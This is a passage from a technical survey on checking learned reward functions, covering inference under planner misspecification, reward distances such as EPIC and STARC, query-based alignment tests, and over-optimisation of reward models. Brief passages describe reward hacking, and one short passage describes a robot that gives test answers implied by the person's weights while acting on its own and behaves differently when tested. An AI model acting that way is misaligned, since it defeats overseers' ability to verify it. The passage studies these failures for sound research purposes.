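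In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more rewarding. If the person chooses 0.99 and we model them as a Boltzmann planner, we infer that θ is high. But people with θ below 0.001 might have a habit that makes them a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is narrow enough, this habit barely affects the divergence, yet it makes a θ near 0 the best explanation of the choice. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice because the construction places the habit at exactly the actions in the data.

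They exclude these habits with a condition called strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that has become less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. Under this condition, they prove that

average ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where θ̂ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

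How much this guarantees depends on c. In the cake example, let θ be the difference in worth between the dishes, with β at 1. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing cake. This is 0.16 when p is 80% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. If some possible values of θ make choices 99% predictable, the bound is about 16 times looser than if no value makes them more than 80% predictable.

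Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula gives a bound of 4.4. The divergence would be about that large if a person always took an action to which the assumed planner gave a probability of about 1%. The bound falls to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it rules out very little in this case.

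These results are compatible with the negative ones because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify θ uniquely, which rules out adding offsetting rewards as in the pub example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards, since 0.01 and −0.01 are close but express opposite preferences, while 1 and 100 are far apart but express the same one. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

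In each of their experiments, the researchers infer one unknown number. In three small grids, it is the reward for reaching a distant goal past lava, with a nearer stopping point worth 1. The simulated people either underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go astray or discounted future rewards too steeply. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown is the position of the landing pad. The researchers recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. To create the assumed models of the human, they mixed it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions. The more of the human policy a mixture contained, the more accurately they could infer the pad's position. They found no case in which a small divergence between the assumed and true policies led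 to a large error in the inferred number.

This is good evidence that ordinary biases need not cause the worst case when the form of the reward is known. It is weaker evidence for rewards with many unknowns, because reward shaping cannot occur when the only unknown is a single position. Every mixture also moved the modelled planner directly towards the true one, whereas a real improvement to a model might correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

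### Options the person never considered

A planner can describe exactly how someone chooses and still lead to the wrong inferred reward if it includes options that the person did not have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they have not noticed a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

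The researchers simulated this problem in four 20-by-20 grids with lava, where reaching a corner was worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set, and a robot interpreted it as the best path from another. Regret is how much less true reward the robot then earned than it would have after learning with the correct set. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

| How the sets differed | Mean regret | Largest regret |
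|---|---|---|
| Both had the best path, and each had some that the other lacked | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Only the robot's had the best path, and it included all the person's paths | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Only the robot's had the best path, and each had some that the other lacked | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference. A few cases with very high regret raised the average in the last row. In one of them, the person had only bad paths to choose from and demonstrated the least bad. That path was the longest in the robot's set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava.

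Regret can also be negative, because a wrong set of options sometimes makes the robot more confident in the right answer. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel on average if the person would choose the same path from either set, and if the case with the person's and robot's sets swapped is equally likely. But real mistakes about options tend to run in one direction. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean "end", and so never considered a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67.

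Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, since the worst results came when the person could choose paths that the robot's set left out. That would not help in the peanuts example, where the robot's set was already too large. There, a verifier would need to find out what the shopper had noticed.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who orders salad may enjoy it or may only want to be healthy. In the second case, a helpful assistant should look for healthy food that the person likes better. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learned rewards that mix up these cases. Let r be the true reward for being in a state and V the state's value, which includes what the person can expect to gain from there later. A learned reward conflates the two to degree w if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

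(1 − w)r + wV.

Their main example has three states and can be pictured as a game. A player waits for a ladder, which appears with probability ε at each step when the player tries to move on. Being on the ladder gives a reward of −1, and the player can stay there or go on to a key, which gives a reward of M. After taking the key, the player goes back to waiting. The player aims to maximize the average reward per step. The table uses M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and its values are relative to waiting.

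| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Key | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

Under the true reward, a player who always moves on earns an average of 9.8 per step. Under the learned reward, the same player averages 10.7, but staying on the ladder earns 97.0 at every step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays on the ladder forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this game. With these numbers, any w above about 0.011 has the same effect.

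Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small w is, provided M is large enough and ε small enough; ε below w/3 and M above 9/w² are sufficient. Potential shaping could add the same values harmlessly, because it would subtract the ladder's value after each step the agent spent there, even if the agent stayed. The conflated reward adds the ladder's value at every step the agent spends there, without subtracting it.

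Conflation is dangerous in the game because the agent can't return often to the state with the high reward and can linger in a state that is valuable only as a route there. Marklund and colleagues find the same two features in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key. They caution that the exact formula for conflation probably won't hold in real settings, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

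### What a good fit can hide

A wrong planner sometimes produces poor predictions. If someone chooses an option outside the assumed set, the set must be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard planners. But a flexible reward can fit the data even when the planner is wrong. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that takes every action at least occasionally is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. If the verifier puts no limits on the reward, behaviour in one environment can never count against the Boltzmann planner or her choice of discount factor.

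Comparisons between clips can hide the conflation of means and ends in the same way. The Bradley–Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used adds up the rewards within each clip. But a person may also consider what a clip leads to and prefer one that ends on the ladder because the key is near. Marklund and colleagues assume that people count the value of the final state. They prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states.

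In a smaller version of the game, the key is worth 4 and ε is 0.1, so the values of waiting, the ladder and the key are 0, 2.5 and 3.75. People prefer a step onto the ladder to more waiting 92% of the time, and a step to the key over staying on the ladder 78% of the time. A learned reward of 0, 2.5 and 3.75 predicts both figures exactly, and it would predict new comparisons of the same kind just as well. But an agent that maximises this reward stays on the ladder and earns −1 per step, when moving on would earn 0.25.

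Longer clips would expose the error. Suppose one clip shows a step of waiting and then five on the ladder, while another shows six steps of waiting. By the same rule, the person counts four ladder steps at −1 and the final one at its value of 2.5, a total of −1.5, and so prefers the ladder clip only 18% of the time. The learned reward for that clip totals 12.5, which predicts that the person will almost always prefer it. A verifier who tested only clips like those used in training would miss this error. Training on longer clips would not be enough to fix it, because the method would then return a mixture of reward and value, and in the larger game a mixture with little more than 1% value was enough to keep the agent on the ladder.

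## Checking against an objective that is written down

The ladder error in the last section was hard to find because the verifier could only compare the learned reward with people's choices. If she has a reference reward, which is a written reward function that she treats as correct for the check, she can measure how far the learned reward is from it or test how well an agent scores on it.

The true reward is available mainly in simulations and benchmarks, where researchers write it themselves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, say that a learned reward can rarely be compared with the true one anywhere else. They suggest that a benchmark could use a stand-in, such as a reward model trained on a large set of human data. That check would miss any mistake that the stand-in and the learned reward share.

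Researchers have usually checked a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent by the reference. This is slow, and the score can mislead. An agent may do badly because its training failed, even though the reward is right. It may also do well when the reward is wrong about options it did not take, as with the inferred reward that got only the diner's favourite dish right.

### Comparing rewards with EPIC

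Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly doesn't work either, because potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look unrelated. In the Home-Shop world, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.21 across the four transitions, although they lead to the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which has three steps.

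The first step removes the shaping. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when chance picks the action and the next state, and let M̄ be the average of M over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄.

Shaping subtracts a state's potential from every reward for leaving that state, and so from M(s) as well. Subtracting M(s) therefore adds the potential back. The term γM(s′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant.

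| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Shop | −1 | 8 | 0.175 |
| Stay at Shop | 2 | 1 | 1.675 |
| Stay at Home | 0 | 0 | −0.175 |
| Shop to Home | 0 | −10 | −1.675 |

For the trip from Home to Shop, the true reward has an M of −0.5 at Home, 1 at Shop and 0.25 on average, so C is −1 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.175. The shaped reward has an M of 4 at Home, −4.5 at Shop and −0.25 on average, so C is 8 − 4.05 − 4 + 0.225 = 0.175.

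The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, called the coverage distribution. A correlation ignores units, so doubling every reward makes no difference. The third step turns the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, as with the two rewards in the table. A correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum of 1.

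EPIC can detect differences between rewards that an agent's behaviour in one environment does not reveal. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid. An agent trained where every move succeeds would behave identically under both. If the ground is slippery, only one of the rewards makes it worthwhile to accept a penalty of 1 to keep away from squares with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

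### What the distance predicts about regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its regret under the reference reward R is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the reference rewards. K depends on the coverage distribution. It has to be large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

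An experiment in a simulated maze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, shows why coverage matters. Four methods learned rewards from artificial data based on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues added a fifth reward, "Mirage", designed to score misleadingly well on distance measures. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They trained agents on each reward and scored them by the true reward, where returns closer to zero are better.

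| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return in the maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
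| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 with the wall moved. Among the four learned rewards, those at a small distance from the true reward produced agents with good returns, even in the maze that was not used to calculate the distance. But with random moves as the coverage distribution, Mirage was closest to the true reward and still produced one of the worst agents. Random moves rarely reach the spot behind the wall, whereas an agent trained on Mirage learns to go there. Adding an expert's moves, which often get round the wall, exposed the problem. The coverage distribution therefore needs to include the places where a trained agent would go, which a verifier may not know before training.

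EPIC distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, which helps when the reference is only a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. The verifier still needs separate evidence that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward.

### Leaving out impossible transitions

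EPIC's averages include transitions that no action can produce. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a household robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so its learned reward is arbitrary. That reward still affects the averages that EPIC uses to judge ordinary movements.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions. When it converts the reward for moving from s to s′, it averages over states that can follow s and states that can follow s′. One average pairs states from these two groups and may still include impossible moves, but they are much closer to real ones than teleporting is. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD reflected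 the similarity of learned rewards better than EPIC did.

A verifier who leaves out moves that are impossible now learns less about what would happen if they became possible. In the Home-Shop world, for example, someone who set out for the shop could end up back at Home only after the shop closed. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change between training and use.

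### When a small distance hides a large regret

Even with full coverage and a fixed environment, a learned reward can have a small EPIC distance from the true reward and still produce the worst possible behaviour. In the larger ladder game, the true rewards for waiting, the ladder and the key are 0, −1 and 1,000, and the learned rewards are 0, 97 and 999. If all pairs of states count equally, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.996 and the EPIC distance is 0.04, but an agent that maximises the learned reward stays on the ladder forever.

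The key dominates the correlation because its reward is so large, but a player can rarely reach it. The best policy earns 9.8 per step and the worst loses 1. EPIC's bound on regret depends on the size of the rewards, not on the narrower range that policies can earn. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is above 400,000, while the gap between the best and worst policies is only about 11,000.

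Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define two properties that a better distance should have. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under reward R₁, and let the range of J₁ be the difference between its highest and lowest values. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

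A small distance guarantees that an agent loses little under R₁ when it switches to any policy that scores at least as high under R₂. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such switch loses at least L × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then guarantees that some such switch loses a lot under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property and that DARD lacks comparable guarantees.

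They also construct a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) and prove that every member is both sound and complete. Each distance compares two reward functions in three steps. The first step removes potential shaping from each function and averages its rewards over next states, using the environment's own probabilities. The second divides each result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. One way to do the first step is to pick a policy and replace each reward with how much the expected return changes if the agent takes that action once and then follows the policy, rather than following the policy throughout.

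For the ladder game, let the chosen policy be to move on at every opportunity, and let the discount factor be close to 1.

| Action taken once | Change in return, true reward | Change in return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | 0 | 0 |
| Keep waiting | −9.8 | −10.7 |
| Stay on the ladder | −10.8 | 86.3 |

Dividing each column by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) gives −0.67 and −0.74 for the two kinds of delay under the true reward, and −0.12 and 0.99 under the learned reward. The distance between the columns is 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 2, so STARC detects the error that EPIC almost entirely missed.

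A verifier still cannot use a single number, such as 0.1, as the pass mark in every environment. Soundness requires only that some constant U exists, and U can vary between environments. The distance also depends on the environment, which Gleave and colleagues point out is unavoidable for any distance with a lower bound on regret. If chance alone determined every next state, all policies would earn the same reward, so no error in the reward function could cause any regret.

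Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. They calculated how well each one tracked regret, using only the best policies for each reward. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same scaling. Summing absolute instead of squared differences raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The choice of scaling mattered a great deal, since EPIC's first step had a correlation of only 0.052 when combined with an unsuitable one.

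### Estimating a distance from limited data

Calculating these distances exactly requires knowing every reward and transition probability, so a verifier of a large system has to estimate them from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with five hand-written rewards in Reacher, a simulated task of reaching a target. They gave one random potential shaping, so its true distance from the reference was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the reverse of the reference. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a verifier that required a distance below 0.5 would have rejected the shaped reward, which is equivalent to the reference. Skalse and colleagues think its estimate was so high because their method adds up absolute values, so errors in opposite directions accumulate instead of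 cancelling.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study what happens when most transitions are missing from the sample. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. EPIC's estimate divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number expected with full coverage, so its averages no longer cancel the shaping when transitions are missing. In an example with eight states, the researchers applied 1,000 random shapings to one reward and converted the reward for the same transition each time. The result never varied with full coverage, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

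SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) averages over the transitions in the sample and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. If few of the missing transitions follow the environment's dynamics, the upper limit on its relative shaping error is provably half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. In a 20-by-20 grid where only moves to neighbouring squares were possible, EPIC did little better than a direct comparison of the raw rewards, while SRRD came much closer to showing that two shaped versions of a reward were equivalent.

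Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward had come from. They tried four kinds of reward in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With rewards based on the StarCraft II game score, SRRD identified 76.5% of agents correctly, against 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. These results show that SRRD is good at telling agents apart, but they don't measure how much regret a learned reward would cause, which a verifier needs to know. The researchers prove that SRRD bounds this regret. Their experiments did not include a STARC distance, which they criticise for requiring a lot of computation.

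### Testing an agent with a few questions

Sometimes the verifier has a finished agent to check instead of a learned reward. Brown and colleagues designed their short tests for this case. They call an agent exactly aligned if its policy has no regret from any state.

The person's reward and the robot's are both assumed to be weighted sums of the same features. In one example, a robot moves around an island, and the features are whether a square is the goal, ground or water. The person's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for ground and −50 for water. The robot's weights need not match these exactly, as long as every policy that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the person's.

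For each state, the tester picks a best action and a worse action under the person's reward. For each action, she calculates how often the robot would visit each kind of square, with later visits discounted, if it took that action and then acted as the person would want. The robot's weights must give the best action a strictly higher value than the worse one. Each requirement is a linear inequality, and the weights that satisfy all of them form what Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. Any robot whose weights lie inside it is exactly aligned. A robot with all its weights at zero fails because it is indifferent between the actions.

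A version of the island with one square of each kind shows how few questions this can require. From the ground, the robot can go to the goal, stay put or enter the water. From the water, it can return to the ground or stay where it is. Reaching the goal ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. If g, l and w are the robot's weights for goal, ground and water, the inequalities are:

- 0.1g > l, so that it goes to the goal instead of waiting on the ground.
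- 0.09g + 0.1l > w, so that it leaves the water instead of waiting there.
- 0.19g > w + 0.9l, so that it goes to the goal instead of entering the water.

The third inequality is the sum of the first two, so the tester can drop it. She only needs to ask whether the robot prefers going to the goal immediately or waiting a step first, and whether it prefers leaving the water immediately or waiting there a step first.

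| Robot's weights for goal, ground and water | On the ground | In the water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 | Go at once | Leave at once | Aligned |
| 10, −5, −5 | Go at once | Leave at once | Aligned |
| 10, 2, −50 | Wait | Leave at once | Misaligned |
| 10, −5, 5 | Go at once | Wait | Misaligned |

The second robot passes even though its reward function penalizes ground as much as water, because this small map never forces a choice between a long route over ground and a shortcut through water. Brown and colleagues use a larger map, where two preference questions are again enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ground, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ground to crossing water.

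### What each kind of question costs

Brown and colleagues show that a tester can also question the robot about its weights, rewards or values. The table gives the number of questions for k features, where an action can lead to at most d next states. The last column gives the number for the three-square island, where k is 3 and d is 1.

| What the robot reports | Number of questions | On the small island |
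|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward of particular states | At most k | 3 |
| The value of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
| Which of two paths it prefers | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required if paths are random | 2 well-chosen questions |

The first three kinds of question let the tester reconstruct the weights and then check the inequalities. These questions suit a learned reward better than a finished agent, because a trained policy network usually contains no separate reward weights. Preference questions avoid this problem if the answers reflect what the agent pursues.

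A tester who can only ask what the robot would do in a given state cannot establish exact alignment. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between a right and a wrong action passes 20 such questions about one time in a million. One that acts correctly 99.9% of the time passes 100 questions about 90% of the time. More questions make these false passes rarer, but no finite number rules them out. If the tester could see the probability of each action in every state, or knew that the robot always acted the same way in the same state, she could check a finite world completely.

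For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which states to ask about, using misaligned agents in random grids. Asking at states along particularly informative paths was nearly perfectly accurate, though it occasionally passed a misaligned agent. Asking only at states tied to the inequalities that the tester could not drop took fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. Asking wherever a wrong move would be a serious mistake took many more questions, and its accuracy depended on how the tester defined "serious".

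### Two environments for every map

A robot that passes on one map may fail on another. The second robot in the island table, for example, would fail if there were a short cut through the water. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to establish ε-value alignment in all environments with the same states and rewards, but the tester must be free to decide where every action leads.

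The test first rescales the person's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. On the island, water becomes 0, ground 0.49 and the goal 1. In both special environments, the robot can either stay in its present state forever or take a gamble that puts it forever in the best state with probability α and in the worst state otherwise. A robot that is on ground and values it at 0.49 should gamble if α is higher than 0.49 and stay if it is lower.

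Suppose the tester allows a regret of 0.2 on the rescaled rewards and the discount factor is 0.9. The proof requires the robot's reward for every state to be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the person's, which is 0.01 here. For ground, gambling therefore has a 48% chance of reaching the goal in the first environment, where the robot should stay put, and a 50% chance in the second, where it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in both environments for every state must have rescaled rewards within 0.01 of the person's. The robot with weights of 10, −5 and −5 would fail because it values ground no more than water, so it would gamble even at 48%.

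The small number of queries understates the work, because each query asks for the robot's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the tester needs about 2,000 answers. The test also requires the robot to respond to very artificial environments as it would to real ones. Even so, the theorem shows that checking a reward can take fewer queries than learning it. The number of whole policies that Amin and Singh's method needs to learn an unknown reward grows with the logarithms of the number of states and of the precision.

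### Tests built from human preferences

In practice, the tester may not be able to write down her reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences in a driving simulator. A simulated human compared pairs of car trajectories, and an algorithm used the answers to estimate the simulated human's reward and kept the most useful comparisons as test questions. To allow a small amount of regret, the algorithm removed questions where the two trajectories were almost equally good. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them contained only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences improved accuracy very little.

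These figures measure how well a short test reproduces the result of a longer one. The researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. They did not measure the regret from driving with each robot's reward.

In a pilot study with real human preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They supplied the preferences themselves and decided which rewards were aligned by looking at one good trajectory for each. They call this labelling "unjustified", because a reward that looks reasonable on an ordinary drive may cause bad behaviour in situations that don't come up on that drive. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the 28% of errors and some of the apparent successes.

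### When the test's premises fail

The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function. A robot with the right weights but poor planning could answer every preference question correctly and still walk into the water, so a verifier would have to test the robot's competence separately.

The second premise is that the robot and the person care about the same features. Suppose the island robot also values shiny stones, which appear in none of the test's paths. It could answer both questions correctly and later go into the water to get one. Brown and colleagues regard shared linear features as their biggest assumption. They argue that a neural network can learn complicated features, that robots can sometimes detect when a feature is missing and ask about it, and that an approximate set of features may still produce a useful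 test. Learned features allow a weighted sum to represent complicated rewards, but they may still differ from the person's features.

The test also works only if the robot answers truthfully. A robot that could work out the person's weights could give the answers those weights imply while acting on different weights of its own. Watching its actions during the test would help only if it acted the same way afterwards, and some systems behave differently when tested.

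### What worst-case complexity implies

Even with a written objective and full access to a system, checking every possible input can take too much computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites several recent results to argue that no general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended use. According to its summary, Agarwal showed in 2026 that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which pass information in only one direction. For systems that can run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

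Yao showed in 2025 that deciding whether a policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. If someone finds a violation, others can confirm it quickly, but there is no known fast way to show in every case that no violation exists.

These are all worst-case results, and some networks are much easier to check. Many neural networks are built from units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. With 50 such units there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns of active and inactive units, and a checker might have to examine a large share of them. But if 45 units never switch on or off for the inputs that matter, only 32 patterns remain. Within each pattern the network is linear, so standard methods can check a linear requirement quickly. Developers can also make a system easier to check by using a smaller network or restricting its inputs.

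Undecidability likewise applies to a class of programs as a whole, and some programs in the class still have simple proofs. The problem becomes decidable if the system has fixed memory, a limited number of steps and a finite set of possible inputs, because a checker could in principle run every case. Running every case would take far too long for a modern language model.

In Brown and colleagues' test, a tester who knows the robot's weights only has to check a list of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm can shorten beforehand. The test takes little computation because its premises about rationality and shared features rule out most of the ways the robot could differ from the person. Without those premises, a verifier can still try to prove a narrower property, such as that a robot never enters water on a known map.

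## Checking a learned reward against human judgements

Few objectives have a reference reward. If nobody can write down what makes an answer helpful, a verifier can only collect more human judgements and check whether the learned reward agrees with them. The result depends heavily on which outputs people judge and how much of each output they can see.

### What held-out accuracy measures

The usual test of a reward model uses pairs of outputs that people have compared but that were not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs where it scores the output people preferred higher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, describe accuracy as the primary metric for reward models, largely because measuring it requires people's preferences but not the true reward.

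Accuracy estimates how often the reward model would agree with the same raters on further pairs from the same source. If it agrees on 99% of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.6 points either way. But raters make mistakes, so accuracy does not measure how often the reward model is right. Suppose two raters each pick the better answer 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and a reward model that always picks the better answer would agree with either of them on only 90%. If the raters share a bias, a reward model that copies it will score higher than one that does not.

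Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. Ranking a bad answer above a good one counts as one mistake, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

### The remaining 1%

Suppose a language model answers history questions, and 199 in 200 of its answers are ordinary. The true rewards for these answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all exactly right. The remaining 1 in 200 relies on a convincing source that does not exist. The raters check sources and score such an answer −1, but the reward model gives it 2.

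A random pair contains exactly one of these answers with probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1%. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and almost all the others right, so its accuracy is about 99%. A developer then uses the model to pick the best of N answers to each question.

| N | Chosen answers with an invented source | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
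| 10 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.99 | −0.99 |

Choosing the answer with the highest learned reward from a few candidates helps, because it mostly finds better ordinary answers. Beyond about ten candidates, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where a learned verifier chose among N outputs. The true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, but it kept rising, to 0.83, when a check that executed the outputs made the choice instead.

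### When low error permits high regret

Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* puts it. Let ε be the reward model's average error on answers like those people compared, and suppose a new policy gives no answer more than K times as often as it occurs among those answers. The learned reward then misjudges the policy's average reward by at most Kε. The policy with the highest learned reward within this limit has regret of at most 2Kε compared with the best policy within the limit. This bound can be large even when ε is small, because K can be large.

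In the history example, ε is 0.005 × 3 = 0.015, so the bound is 0.3 when K is 10. Allowing a policy that always invents a source requires a K of 200, which raises the bound to 6, three times the whole range of true rewards. If people's comparisons cover every possible answer, a small enough error therefore guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, harmful answers can be so rare in the data that the optimiser can still choose a policy that produces nothing else. Making invented sources ten times rarer would raise the accuracy to 99.9%, but the worst policy would be just as bad.

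Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model, by a weight λ times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting frequency by a number proportional to exp(learned reward/λ). In the example, 2% of its answers have invented sources when λ is 1, 53% when λ is 0.25 and 99.9% when λ is 0.1. But no single weight is safe for every reward model. If the reward model gave those answers a reward of 10 instead of 2, its accuracy would still be 99%, but 98% of the policy's answers would have invented sources even with λ at 1.

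A penalty is more reliable against small errors in the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a good output has a learned reward of 0.62 and a much worse one has 0.64. Before optimisation, the good output has a probability of 49% and the worse one 2%. Without a penalty, the optimiser always chooses the worse output. With a penalty weight λ above about 0.006, the good output remains more common than the worse one.

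The training method matters too. Language models usually learn by policy gradient, which changes the frequency of initially rare outputs slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model errs only on sufficiently rare outputs, training on it for a limited time gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Their condition is strict. In a simplified version of their setting, with an error of 2 and an allowed difference of 0.1 between the policies, the faulty outputs must start with a combined probability below 1 in 220,000 for one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 5 billion for two. Training may still go well when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

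They also find that some reward model errors help training. If a policy often produces a mediocre output at the start, it can get stuck on that output for a long time, and a reward model that scores the output too low can prevent this. Measuring accuracy gives this helpful error the same weight as one that ruins the policy.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons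 and a divergence of at most B, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{B, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers.

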